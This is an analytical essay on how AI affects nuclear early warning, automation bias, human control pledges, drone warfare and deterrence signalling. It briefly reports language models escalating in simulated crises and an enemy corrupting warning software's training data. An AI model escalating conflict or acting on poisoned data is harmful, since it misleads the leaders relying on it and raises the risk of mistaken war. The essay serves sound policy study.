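Nuclear attacks are so rare that even a very accurate warning system will raise mostly false alarms, as in the search for launchers. Say the chance of an attack on any given day is one in a million. The system detects 99 per cent of attacks, and on a day without one it has a one-in-10,000 chance of raising a false alarm. Over a million days, it would produce about one true alarm and 100 false ones. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the chance that an alarm is real:

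(0.99 × 0.000001) ÷ (0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.0001 × 0.999999) ≈ 1 per cent

If AI cut false alarms tenfold, the figure would rise to about 9 per cent. Raising the detection rate from 99 to 100 per cent would barely change it. The table shows results for other assumptions, all invented.

| Situation | Daily chance of attack | Daily chance of false alarm | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
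| Peacetime, one sensor | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1% |
| Peacetime, tenfold fewer false alarms | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 9% |
| Peacetime, two independent sensors must agree | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000,000 | 99% |
| Peacetime, two sensors that sometimes share a fault | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 50% |
| Crisis, one sensor | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 91% |
| Crisis, one sensor, more false alarms | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 9% |

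Adding an independent sensor helps far more than improving the first one. The United States already requires two independent methods, such as satellites and ground-based radars, to confirm a missile attack. In the example, requiring two sensors to agree raises the chance that an alarm is real from 1 to 99 per cent, but the system then misses 2 per cent of attacks instead of 1 per cent.

The gain depends on the sensors failing for different reasons. If the cause of one in every 100 false alarms from the first sensor also set off the second, the figure would drop to about 50 per cent. AI could introduce a shared fault if a single program interpreted the data from both sensors. Depp and Scharre ask whether the United States should require two AI systems with different algorithms and training data, and on these numbers it should.

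In a crisis, leaders have better reason to believe an alarm, provided they have judged the crisis correctly. Leaders who overestimate an opponent's hostility will also overestimate the chance that an alarm is real. False alarms may also become more common when both sides are moving forces and testing each other's defences. Warning software that works well in peacetime could therefore perform worst in a crisis, when leaders are most inclined to believe it.

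Fewer false alarms would not necessarily mean fewer mistaken wars, because leaders may trust the alarms more and so act on a larger share of them. In the peacetime example, AI reduces false alarms from about one every 27 years to one every 270. If leaders previously fired on 1 per cent of false alarms, a mistaken launch becomes less likely if they now fire on fewer than 10 per cent, and more likely if they fire on more than that.

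### Attacks that nobody has recorded

It is uncertain whether AI could deliver a tenfold improvement, because the software would have to learn largely from simulations. Missile tests and space launches provide real recordings of rockets taking off, but a program may still learn the quirks of a simulation instead of the signs of an attack. Su and colleagues point out that there have also been too few nuclear crises to train software that advises leaders.

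Testing has the same problem. To be 95 per cent confident that a system raises a false alarm less than once in 10,000 days, testers would have to run it for about 30,000 days, or 82 years, without one. Showing that the rate was ten times lower would take 820 years. Testers can simulate those days quickly, but the result depends on how realistic the simulation is. Replaying old sensor data would be more realistic, though it still wouldn't include tricks an enemy had saved for an attack.

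An enemy might use such tricks to hide a real attack, by corrupting the training data or sending false signals, while a third party might fake an attack to start a war between two others. Governments also worry about missing a precise, stealthy strike. Su and colleagues note that this fear can push governments to automate faster. It could also lead them to make the software more sensitive, which would cause more false alarms.

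Even accurate software can mislead people through the words it displays. Depp and Scharre give the example of a program that detects signs of a missile being fuelled. An analyst who sees "fueling" on the screen may look for more evidence, whereas "preparing to launch" states a conclusion that the data may not support. Su and colleagues cite the Chinese scholar Lu Chuanying, who warns that the opacity of AI could make leaders doubt a system's decisions in an emergency.

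Shanahan is most concerned about AI outside the formal warning system. One program might pick out vehicles in satellite images, and another might summarise the resulting reports for an intelligence officer. Neither is part of nuclear command and control, but their output could influence what a president believes about an enemy's intentions. If ten such steps were each 99 per cent reliable and failed independently, the chance of at least one error would be about 10 per cent. The president might not know that AI was involved. Shanahan wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. He considers language models too unreliable for this work, and some have escalated in simulated crises.

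### Do people trust the machine too much?

Keeping a person in charge helps only if that person is prepared to disagree with the software. In 2003, American Patriot air-defence units shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq, although people were in the loop both times. The crews did not fully understand the automated systems they were operating. The opposite mistake also happens. When the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, the ship's combat system had correctly identified it as civilian and the crew rejected the identification, according to Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*

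In a 1999 experiment that Horowitz quotes, participants did worse at a monitoring task with a good but imperfect aid than with no aid. They missed events when the aid failed to alert them, and they followed its wrong recommendations even when their training and other reliable instruments contradicted it.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports a much larger experiment, with 9,000 adults in nine countries including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, randomly right or wrong, from an AI program or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

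How often people changed their answers after AI advice depended on their knowledge and experience of AI. The estimated rate was 20 per cent for people with the least background, 25 per cent for those in the middle and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that people with a little knowledge are the most likely to rely on AI too much. Telling participants that the program had been extensively tested, rather than that it was still in testing, raised the rate by less than two percentage points, although this difference should have mattered a lot.

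These results are weaker evidence of automation bias than they may appear. Horowitz and Kahn counted every changed answer, including changes from wrong to right, so a higher rate of changes could partly reflect sensible use of good advice. Very few participants were experts, and only 25 answered both AI knowledge questions correctly, so the estimate for people with the most background depends on a small group.

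To measure errors directly, Kahn and colleagues (2026) gave the same task to 236 West Point cadets and compared them with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer themselves, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9 per cent of trials and civilians in 9.0 per cent. These percentages seem to include trials in which the AI was right. For trials in which it was wrong, the estimates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians, after adjusting for differences between the groups.

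The cadets also paid more attention to how thoroughly the adviser had been tested. They changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of trials when told that it had undergone extensive testing, and in 4.6 per cent when told that testing was still under way. The civilians changed theirs at nearly the same rate in both cases. Military training may explain the difference, but the experiment can't prove it, because the cadets volunteered and took part in 2025, three years after the civilians, by which time many more people had used AI.

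Both groups failed to switch to correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials. The AI gave correct advice in only about half the trials, so this figure seems to include people whose first answer was already right and who had no reason to switch. It is therefore doubtful evidence of algorithm aversion, which Kahn and colleagues take it to show. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a program's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement.

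None of these numbers measures the chance that leaders would fire on a false alarm. That decision would involve several people and be far graver than labelling an aircraft. Higher stakes might make officers more careful, while stress and lack of time might make them defer to the machine. A system's good record could also increase automation bias, and a nuclear warning officer could spend a whole career with a system that had never raised a false alarm. A 2016 review cited by Kahn and colleagues found more automation bias with aids that were always highly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied.

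### Which states would take the risk?

Horowitz expects trust in military AI to pass through three periods. At first, people overestimate what the technology can do and miss its mistakes. Disappointments and accidents then make them trust it too little, even as it improves. He compares this distrust to that of leading Union generals in the American Civil War, who preferred muzzle-loading rifles although better breech-loading ones were available. In the last period, which he calls calibration, experience brings expectations into line with performance.

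He thinks strategic stability is most at risk during the period when people trust AI too much. When they trust it too little, they may ignore software that could have exposed a false alarm. Still, he thinks a little too much distrust might be useful in missile warning, even if the software is good.

The evidence for this sequence is weak. Horowitz himself notes that some technologies, such as DVD players, improved steadily without a period of hype. In his experiment with Kahn, the people with the least background in AI were wary of it, and those who knew a little more were overconfident. The experiment compared different people at one time rather than following a technology over the years, so it doesn't refute the theory, but it doesn't support the proposed order either. AI also changes so quickly that people may never become calibrated. An officer who has learned the weaknesses of one model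 may know little about those of its replacement.

The other half of the theory concerns how much risk a state will accept. A state that is confident in its second-strike force can wait and check an alarm, so it gains little from automating its response. Speed is more valuable to a state that fears losing its weapons or leaders in the first minutes. Horowitz expects North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, to be more tempted to automate than the United States. He suggests that Russia is interested in uncrewed nuclear weapons because its conventional weakness makes it rely more on its nuclear forces.

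If he is right, a country that began to fear for its launchers and submarines would automate more of its warning and response, which could make false alarms more dangerous.

To test this, researchers would have to measure a state's confidence in its forces separately from how much it automates, and rule out the influence of its political system. Horowitz expects autocrats to automate more because they distrust their own officers. Russia and North Korea are both autocracies that worry about their security, so automation there would fit either explanation.

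China could provide a better test. If it becomes more confident as its arsenal grows but still automates more of its nuclear decisions, that would count against the theory. A democracy with a vulnerable nuclear force that automated early would count in its favour. The most convincing evidence would come from changes within one country, such as automating more after losing confidence and less after regaining it. But governments keep most of this secret, and outsiders can't see how much autonomy a system has.

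The three periods would be easier to test. Researchers could give the same officers the same kind of task every year, using software whose true error rate the researchers knew, and record how often the officers followed bad advice or rejected good advice. If Horowitz is right, following bad advice should become less common before rejecting good advice becomes common.

### What governments have promised

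The US Defense Department promised in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Britain promised the same year to maintain "human political control" of its nuclear weapons, whatever use it made of AI. The two countries and France also jointly committed to human control in a 2022 paper for the United Nations, without mentioning AI.

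Congress put part of the American policy into law with the defence act for the 2025 fiscal year. The provision, available in AGORA's online archive of AI laws as *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, states that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons requires "positive human actions". It is worded generally and sets no technical standards or penalties.

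In 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed stronger rules in its defence bill for fiscal year 2027. The bill would write into law standards for human judgement and testing, a list of prohibited uses of AI, and a central record of incidents involving autonomous weapons and military AI. According to a summary by PolicyRisk, it would restrict the use of AI to decide a nuclear launch. Congress set a precedent in the 1980s when it required an "affirmative human decision" for strategic missile defences.

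International commitments are weaker. An American draft of the 2023 Political Declaration on military AI called for human control of nuclear weapons, but according to Shanahan the published version did not mention nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in a non-binding statement that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, call the statement a valuable first step but say much work remains.

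Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed military AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, then told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in "any military decisions" that use AI. In the same interview he described a narrower commitment, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (Reuters, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Voice of America reported that month that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. According to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026), neither government has explained how the agreement would work.

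Bessent's version covers more than the 2024 statement, which dealt only with nuclear weapons, but it may require less, because a person can be "involved" in a decision just by approving whatever a program recommends. Su and colleagues find that states broadly agree on keeping human control but have not defined which actions that control covers.

Depp and Scharre similarly ask whether the American policy would let an officer simply pass an algorithm's recommendation to the president, or would require the officer to examine the data and reach an independent judgement first. They also ask whether the person's job is to analyse the evidence or only to step in when the software fails. Someone who watches a reliable machine for hours is unlikely to notice a rare fault and react correctly.

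A government could also lose contact with a nuclear-armed drone, such as an uncrewed bomber or submarine, that it had sent on patrol without deciding to attack. With a missile, it makes that decision before launch. In 2017, a small US Army drone flew more than 600 miles, from southern Arizona to Denver, after its operators lost contact with it. Depp and Scharre want the United States to rule out nuclear weapons on any drone designed to return from its mission.

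It isn't clear how much nuclear command already uses AI. Shanahan wrote in 2025 that there was no evidence any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its command systems. But in a statement to the Senate that March, quoted in Hays's *On the Precipice* (2026), General Cotton described opportunities to move towards adopting AI in the "nuclear systems architecture", while promising that AI would remain subordinate to human authority. In June 2026, Scharre and Depp reported that nuclear uses of AI were "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence and office work, though work on AI for the cybersecurity of nuclear command continued. Kimball writes in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) that the American, Chinese and Russian militaries are racing to add AI to nuclear command, but he names no specific systems.

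Horowitz suggests an agreement on autonomous incidents, modelled on the US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement. Governments would notify one another about some autonomous systems and share information after accidents. This could help in peacetime, but in a crisis a government would find it hard to convince an opponent that a software failure was an accident.

Kimball wants nuclear states to report regularly on their use of AI, allow independent audits and build in automatic barriers to escalation. He also wants them to move away from plans for prompt retaliation. This last change would do the most to prevent a mistaken war, because leaders whose forces could survive an attack can wait to see whether warheads land instead of trusting an alarm.

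## Does AI strengthen or weaken conventional deterrence?

Conventional deterrence relies mainly on denial, which means convincing an attacker that an attack would fail. AI strengthens deterrence by making attacks more likely to fail, and weakens it by making them seem worth the risk. An invasion across water, such as a Chinese attack on Taiwan, could involve both effects. The attacker has to gather a fleet, cross open sea and land an army, all within range of the defender's weapons.

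### Stopping a fleet at sea

AI can make it harder to gather a fleet in secret. Software can compare daily pictures of every port and flag unusual numbers of ships or troops. Mahnken, Sharp and Kim call the result "deterrence by detection" (cited in Lin-Greenberg, 2022, *Wargame of Drones*). A defender that sees an attack coming can move its forces into position, and an attacker that expects this has less hope of a quick win.

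Cheap drones make the crossing and the landing more dangerous. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024) recommends that Taiwan acquire drone boats, undersea drones and large numbers of aerial drones that need no runway. The aerial drones would include small explosive ones that a pilot steers into landing troops using video from the drone's camera. China would try to jam the radio link, so CNAS also favours investing in autonomous terminal guidance, software that steers a drone over the last part of its flight.

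Suppose, using invented numbers, that China sends 100 landing ships and Taiwan must disable 40 to defeat the invasion. If each drone has a 10 per cent chance of disabling a ship, Taiwan needs about 400 drones. If jamming cuts that chance to 2 per cent, it needs about 2,000. Guidance software that raised the chance to 8 per cent would reduce the number to about 500.

China would have drones too, and could use them against Taiwan's coastal defences and any American ships that came to help. Pettyjohn and Campbell (2026), in *Countering the Swarm*, expect drones to threaten American forces in any future conflict. China could also build more of them. The Hoover Institution puts the Chinese company DJI's share of the world market for small commercial drones at 76 per cent, and finds that American and European producers can't make advanced drones in the thousands that a long war would need. Stacie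 Pettyjohn concluded from the war in Ukraine that drones had so far extended existing ways of fighting without revolutionising them (CNAS, 2024).

Whether attackers or defenders gain may depend on how much both sides have invested. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe modelled this in a 2019 article, which Grauer (2020) summarises in *Article Review 137*. They found that in cyberwar, growing investment first helps attackers and later defenders. For example, suppose both sides search the defender's software for flaws, and each has the same independent chance p of finding any given one. The attacker can exploit only the flaws it finds and the defender misses. The chance of this for any given flaw is p × (1 − p), which is 9 per cent when p is 10 per cent, 25 per cent when p is 50 per cent, and 9 per cent again when p is 90 per cent. Drone swarms could follow the same pattern, perhaps because a defender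 with enough drones can cover every beach. More precision-guided missiles, by contrast, mainly help attackers.

Cheap drones probably help the defender more than the attacker when an invasion has to cross water. Landing ships are few, expensive and exposed for hours, while drones are easy to hide and replace. Drones would help Taiwan less against a blockade, which China could enforce from further away.

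### Why moving first may pay

Taiwan's drones can stop a fleet only if they survive until it sails, and a surprise attack on their storage sites might destroy many of them. Lanchester's square law, a simple model of combat, shows how much striking first could help. If two sides each have 1,000 drones that can attack any of the other's, they wipe each other out. If one side first destroys half of the other's drones without loss, it wins with about 866 left (√(1,000² − 500²)). If the victim has hidden its drones so well that the first strike destroys only 5 per cent, the attacker still wins, but with about 312 left.

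Shared control networks also create a temptation to strike first. Jacquelyn Schneider, whose work Grauer also reviews, argues that crises are more dangerous when armed forces depend on centralised information systems, because one attack can disable so much. A single attack would disable less of a force whose networks are more dispersed. Autonomous drones could therefore reduce the incentive to strike first, because they can operate without a central controller.

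Sacks (2023) is more worried in *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence*. He argues that Chinese strategy stresses seizing the initiative early, often by escalating before an opponent can react, and that secrecy about autonomous weapons makes it hard to tell whether a rival wants them for attack or defence.

Uncertainty about untested weapons can also lead both sides to risk war. Suppose two states dispute an island worth 100 to each, and each would lose 10 by fighting, whoever wins. If both think the odds are even, each expects 40 from war, so both would prefer to split the island's value equally, for 50 each. But if each believes its own AI gives it a 70 per cent chance of winning, each expects 60 from war, and no division of 100 can give both that much. Uncertainty leads to war here only because both sides are too optimistic. If both doubted their weapons, they would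 have more reason to settle.

Sacks applies a similar idea to a naval blockade in which a defender programs uncrewed vessels to attack any foreign ship that comes too close. The result depends on whether the vessels work predictably and whether the defender has convinced the attacker that they do.

| | Attacker is convinced | Attacker is not convinced |
|---|---|---|
| Vessels work predictably | A tripwire that both sides understand | The attacker has to guess |
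| Vessels don't work predictably | A successful bluff | Brinkmanship, because neither side knows what will happen |

Sacks considers the tripwire the most stable of the four and suggests that revealing a new weapon in a large exercise may deter more than hiding it. But revealing it also lets the opponent start working on a countermeasure.

### Fighting at machine speed

*When Speed Kills* (2019), by Michael Horowitz, examines how autonomous weapons would affect deterrence. It concentrates on two features of these weapons, greater speed and less human control over choices in battle, according to GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*. A military that reacts faster than its opponent may win before the opponent can organise a defence. But it may also lose faster, as Horowitz pointed out at an event covered in NTI's *Risky Business*. If both sides expect the first few hours to decide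 a war, neither wants to let the other strike first.

According to Grauer, Horowitz also argued that leaders might hesitate to strike first because they would not know how reliable their own weapons were or how the enemy's weapons were programmed to respond.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz extends the argument to nuclear weapons. A government that fears losing a conventional war in hours may worry that it won't have time for a reasoned decision about nuclear use. It could respond by adopting launch on warning, or by authorising commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons. Either would make an accidental nuclear war more likely, even if AI were never used in nuclear weapons systems.

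Some combat is already too fast for people. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises* (2018) gives the example of the Phalanx, a last-ditch defence on American warships. If a missile flies at 900 m a second and the ship first detects it 9 km away, the crew has ten seconds to respond.

But software can't speed up every part of a war. If a fleet takes six hours to cross a strait and its commanders spend another hour making decisions, cutting that hour to a minute shortens the operation from seven hours to about six. Faster decisions matter more in air combat, missile defence and cyberattacks, where decisions take up much of the time. Horowitz's argument is therefore strongest for the opening of a war, when each side tries to destroy the other's aircraft, air defences and networks.

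Horowitz's main reply, which he also makes about early warning, is that armed forces want weapons they can test and control. AI is difficult to validate, which is a key obstacle to the American military adopting it. He adds that nuclear war plans already allow for conventional defeat, so even a rapid defeat would not necessarily undermine nuclear deterrence.

This argument is more convincing for peacetime than for a war that is going badly, when a government may accept weapons it would otherwise have rejected. Horowitz notes that political leaders may also push for faster adoption than their officers want. A military can also test its own software thoroughly without learning how it will interact with an enemy's. Suppose each side programs its drones to answer any attack with twice as many shots. One stray shot would draw two in reply, then four, and the tenth reply would be 1,024 shots. At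 one reply a second, this would take ten seconds, even with both programs working as intended.

### What players did when unsure of a rival's AI

In early 2023, researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) tested how uncertainty about a rival's AI affects decisions in a crisis. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes two games with 29 players, each with at least ten years of national security experience. The players represented Green, whose ally Orange had a maritime dispute with Purple. Green and Purple both had nuclear weapons. The organisers scripted Purple's moves so that the crisis grew worse whatever the players did.

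The researchers randomly assigned players to two groups. One received an estimate of Purple's AI capabilities, while the other knew that Purple had AI but not how extensively Purple used it. Everything else was the same.

In the first round, players chose three responses from a list of 24 diplomatic, informational, military and economic options, graded from 1 to 6 by how escalatory they were. The two groups did not differ significantly in the kinds of response they chose or in their average strength. But the players who were unsure about Purple's AI chose the mildest options only four times, compared with ten times in the other group. Level 3 options made up 60 per cent of their choices, compared with 36 per cent in the other group. CSIS interprets this as an attempt to find out what Purple could do.

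Purple then fired missiles at Orange's bases and killed four Green advisers. Players who knew about Purple's AI leaned towards attacking the systems that helped Purple's commanders make decisions, hoping to slow the war down, while the others preferred to attack Purple's weapons. This difference was not statistically significant either.

In the third round, Purple launched widespread conventional strikes and threatened to use nuclear weapons. The informed players responded with limited strikes. The unsure players responded with stronger non-nuclear attacks because they thought these might end the fighting. The difference was significant, though the two groups gave similar estimates of the nuclear risk.

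The CSIS games can't support its conclusion that AI is as likely to stabilise a crisis as to destabilise it. Both groups faced a rival with AI, so the experiment tested the effect of knowing about the AI, not the effect of the AI itself. With only about 15 players in each group, the games would probably have detected a difference between 25 and 75 per cent, but not one between 40 and 60. CSIS also reports about six comparisons. Even if uncertainty had no effect, the chance that at least one of six independent comparisons would be significant at the usual 5 per cent threshold is roughly 26 per cent. The finding that unsure players hit harder is plausible, but it needs to be tested in a larger experiment.

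### When the aircraft has no crew

Drones also change what a state risks by sending aircraft into disputed territory. Horowitz, Scharre and FitzGerald (2017) surveyed people about a territorial dispute, in which half the respondents read about drones and half about crewed aircraft. Respondents said whether they would deploy aircraft that had a 50 per cent chance of being shot down, whether they would shoot down the other country's aircraft, and whether they would retaliate for a loss by shooting down the next military plane the other country sent, crewed or not.

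Two sources report conflicting results. CNAS's *Drone Proliferation and the Use of Force* gives figures for 259 members of the American public. *Drone Use Influences Choice to Start or Escalate Conflicts*, from the American defence association AFCEA, gives different figures but does not specify which respondents they cover.

| Share in favour | CNAS, drone | CNAS, crewed | AFCEA, drone | AFCEA, crewed |
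|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deploying the aircraft | Almost 52% | About 42% | Almost 70% | 38% |
| Shooting down the other country's aircraft | 72% | 45% | 71% | 58% |
| Retaliating for a loss | 23% | 64% | 23% | 67% |

The survey also covered 656 people with an interest in defence, nearly half of whom had served in the military, and 263 members of the Indian public. AFCEA's figures might come from one of these groups or from all three combined. But CNAS says the gap on deployment was largest among the American public, which is hard to reconcile with AFCEA's gap of 32 points. Both sets of figures show a gap in the same direction. But in the Indian group, the differences on shooting down aircraft and on retaliation were not statistically significant, and respondents were much more willing than the Americans to retaliate for a lost drone.

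Lin-Greenberg studied the last question with wargames. He divided 28 people with military experience into seven teams and gave each team 30 minutes to plan a response after a fictional country, Katunia, shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft. The aircraft was a Predator drone for four teams and, for the other three, an MC-12 with four people on board, all of whom died.

All three teams that lost a crew recommended military strikes, but none of the teams that lost a drone did. If the same three teams would have chosen strikes whichever aircraft they lost, random assignment would have produced this split one time in 35. The teams that lost a drone proposed measures such as a diplomatic protest, fighter escorts or a show of force, and one of them agreed that "We are not going to war over a Predator". The drone teams still worried that ignoring the loss would invite more attacks.

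In a separate survey of 158 American officers, Lin-Greenberg found that respondents chose milder responses to losing a drone than to losing a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot had been rescued. Real cases fit the pattern. Russia took no visible action when Turkey shot down one of its drones in October 2015, but it bombed Turkish-backed rebels in Syria after Turkey shot down a crewed jet a month later. In 2019 the United States answered Iran's destruction of a $130 million drone with a cyberattack, and President Trump said a crew would have made "a big, big difference".

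In his dissertation, *Remote Controlled Restraint*, Lin-Greenberg (2019) argues that drones lead states to use force more often but make each use less likely to escalate. The CNAS figures show how both can be true, if each percentage is treated very roughly as the chance that a government would take that step. The chance that one side deploys an aircraft and the other shoots it down is then 0.52 × 0.72, or 37 per cent, for drones and 0.42 × 0.45, or 19 per cent, for crewed aircraft. Multiplying by the chance of retaliation gives 9 per cent for drones and 12 per cent for crewed aircraft, so drones produce about twice as many shootdowns but fewer cases of retaliation. AFCEA's figures show the same pattern, with 11 per cent for drones and 15 per cent for crewed aircraft.

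This advantage disappears if states deploy drones often enough. The CNAS figures imply that total retaliation would be higher with drones once governments sent them about 1.4 times as often as crewed aircraft. That could easily happen, since a crewed MC-12 costs $17 million and a Predator drone just over $4 million. Lin-Greenberg also accepts that repeated losses could provoke a stronger response.

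All this evidence is about remotely piloted aircraft. An autonomous drone would also put no crew at risk, so a government that lost one might show the same restraint. But if the drone killed someone by mistake, the victim's government would have a reason to retaliate and might not believe that a machine had made the decision.

### How a conventional war reaches nuclear forces

Even a war that both sides want to keep conventional can threaten nuclear weapons. Horowitz warns that this may happen when conventional and nuclear forces share command systems. For example, a radar that warns of nuclear missiles might also help direct air defences. An enemy that destroys it to protect its aircraft also leaves the victim less able to detect a nuclear attack. In the third round of the CSIS games, Purple attacked early-warning radars and bomber bases. In the previous round, some players had worried that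 cutting Purple's communications would leave its AI basing its advice on outdated information.

Suppose a government thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that its enemy is preparing a nuclear first strike. Before such a strike, the enemy would certainly destroy the radar that serves the government's nuclear forces. If the radar also directs air defences, suppose the enemy would destroy it in 20 per cent of purely conventional wars. Losing the radar should then raise the government's estimate of the chance of a nuclear strike to about 5 per cent. If the radar served only nuclear forces and the enemy would destroy it in just 1 per cent of conventional wars, the estimate should rise to about 50 per cent. Sharing systems between nuclear and conventional forces therefore makes an attack on them less alarming but far more likely.

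AI could increase this danger if software chose targets purely for their value in the conventional war. A radar used by both conventional and nuclear forces would rank highly, and the software would ignore its nuclear role unless someone had programmed it to consider that.

Many bombers can also carry both conventional and nuclear weapons. Russia had been firing cruise missiles at Ukrainian cities from its Tu-95, Tu-160 and Tu-22M3 bombers, which are also part of its nuclear forces. On 1 June 2025, Ukraine attacked these bombers with small drones hidden in lorries near four Russian airbases. *Operation Spiderweb* (Global Rift, 2026) describes how the lorries' roofs slid open and the drones set bombers on fire from the Arctic Circle to Siberia. One base, Belaya, was more than 4,000 km from Ukraine. The operation took a year and a half to prepare.

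AI's role in the attack isn't established. The bombers were parked in the open at known bases, so Ukraine did not need AI to search a large area for them, and lorries carried the drones within range. Footage Ukraine released shows a drone's camera view overlaid with flight readings. A remote pilot could have used this view, but the footage doesn't rule out software steering some of the drones. Autonomy would have been most useful if Russia had jammed the radio links. AI has since become more prominent in the war, and Poda (2026) reports in *How AI is fighting in the war in Ukraine* that it has helped Russian drones pick their own targets.

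Ukraine's attack shows that a state without nuclear weapons can destroy part of a nuclear power's arsenal with cheap equipment. Russia's nuclear weapons did not deter the attack, and Russia did not use them in response. One likely reason is that its missile submarines, silos and mobile launchers were untouched, so it could still retaliate against a nuclear attack. A similar raid on mobile launchers in their garrisons would be far more dangerous, and Israel used smuggled drones against Iranian launchers in the same month as Ukraine's attack. American bombers also stand at known bases, which may be why the attack "served as a warning to the United States", as quoted in *One year ago, Ukraine launched Operation Spiderweb to destroy billions of dollars* (Amir, 2026).

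Governments could reduce the danger by keeping nuclear-armed bombers at separate bases and giving nuclear forces their own radars and communications. This would help an enemy that wanted to avoid nuclear war to steer clear of those forces, but it would also make them easier to identify for an enemy planning a disarming strike.

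## What does the stability debate leave out, and do machines make weaker signals than soldiers?

Studies of strategic stability mostly examine whether a state's weapons would survive an attack and whether anyone would gain by striking first. Even when the weapons would survive and nobody would gain by striking first, deterrence can fail because an opponent doubts that the state would fight. Writing on AI covers much less about how a state shows its willingness to fight, or how an opponent judges that willingness.

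NATO's border with Russia is an example. Russia, the United States, Britain and France all have missile submarines that no attacker could count on finding, so neither side can expect to disarm the other. Yet in Defense News' *NATO eastern deterrence strategy takes shape around autonomous zone* (2026), Brigadier General Jamie Murray, deputy commander of the Estonian Division, says the alliance's most demanding challenge is "a gambling Putin" who sends in a small force and bets that NATO won't react. In Manea's *Interview with Sam Rosenberg* (2026), the US Army officer who led the planning for that border has a similar fear. Rosenberg expects Russia to seize some land before the allies can agree on a response, then use nuclear threats to keep it.

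Suppose Russia values a border town at 1 and would lose 20 in a war with NATO. Seizing the town is then worthwhile if Russia puts the chance that NATO would fight below about 5 per cent (1 in 21). That estimate depends on how much Russia thinks the allies care about the town and on what they have done to show it, so quieter submarines would do little to change it.

Broader work on AI and war often has the same gap. Burdette's *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* covers quantity versus quality, hiding versus finding, centralised versus decentralised command, and cyber offence versus defence. These categories suit a study of fighting, but none of them covers willingness to fight.

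A few authors raised these questions early. In a 2014 essay for the Hoover Institution, the Stanford political scientist Amy Zegart suggested that drones might make cheap signals more effective than "boots on the ground". In 2018, Nathan Leys complained in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises* about a "glaring lack of consideration" of how such weapons might affect the behaviour of the countries that adopt them. Lonergan includes costly signals of resolve among the things that make a threat credible. CSIS starts from the idea that restraint is harder to encourage when each side knows less about the other's capabilities and resolve, but its games varied only what players knew about a rival's AI, not how much the rival cared about the dispute.

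### Cost, reversibility, visibility and interpretation

AI can change four things about a signal, including what the sender gives up or risks (such as money, soldiers' lives or popularity at home) and whether the sender can take the signal back. A government can recall a fleet, but it can't recall weapons that it has programmed to fire on intruders and then cut off from communication. Automation can therefore be a way for a government to commit itself to carrying out a threat.

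Visibility is whether the opponent notices the signal. Satellites can photograph a division moving to a border, but not a software update that lets drones choose their own targets. Interpretation is what the opponent, or the opponent's software, takes the signal to mean. The National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024) describes a game in which a team playing China backed down when humans played the American advisers. When an AI played the advisers, the team attacked two island groups held by Taiwan, apparently because the players thought the AI was trying to avoid a confrontation.

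One change in equipment can affect several of these at once. A navy that replaces a destroyer with 50 uncrewed boats puts fewer sailors at risk. The boats may be just as visible as the destroyer, but if one opens fire, the opponent may not know whether anyone ordered it to. Cost is the easiest of the four to study separately, because researchers can compare a crewed force with an uncrewed one that does the same job.

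### How a cheap signal can lose its meaning

Suppose a state demands a disputed island from a rival that doesn't know how much the state cares about it. A resolved state values the island at 10 and an unresolved one at 3. For simplicity, either type of state would be certain to win a war, but would suffer losses worth 5. The resolved state would fight if it had to, because it would end up 5 better off. The unresolved state would end up 2 worse off, so its threat is a bluff. The rival gives up the island if it thinks the chance of war is at least 40 per cent.

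The state can now send a signal that lowers its payoff by 4, for example by moving troops. If the rival gives in, the resolved state ends up with 6, more than the 5 it would get from war. The unresolved state would end up with −1, so it doesn't send the signal, and the rival can tell them apart. Any reduction between 3 and 5 would work, because below 3 the unresolved state would gain by copying the signal, and above 5 the resolved state would do better to fight.

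If the state can send drones instead of troops, sending the signal might lower its payoff by only 1. An unresolved state now gains 2 if the rival gives in, so resolved and unresolved states both send drones. If the rival thought there was an even chance that the state was resolved, it still thinks so after seeing the drones. It gives up the island whether or not the state is resolved, so half the time it gives in to a bluff.

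Signalling with drones becomes dangerous when the rival is more sceptical. Suppose the rival initially thinks there is only a 30 per cent chance that the state is resolved. If every unresolved state sent drones, the rival would always resist, and bluffing would no longer help. In equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its own behaviour, unresolved states bluff about 64 per cent of the time and the rival resists two signals in three. Resisting a resolved state leads to war, so the overall chance of war is 20 per cent, compared with zero for the signal that cost 4.

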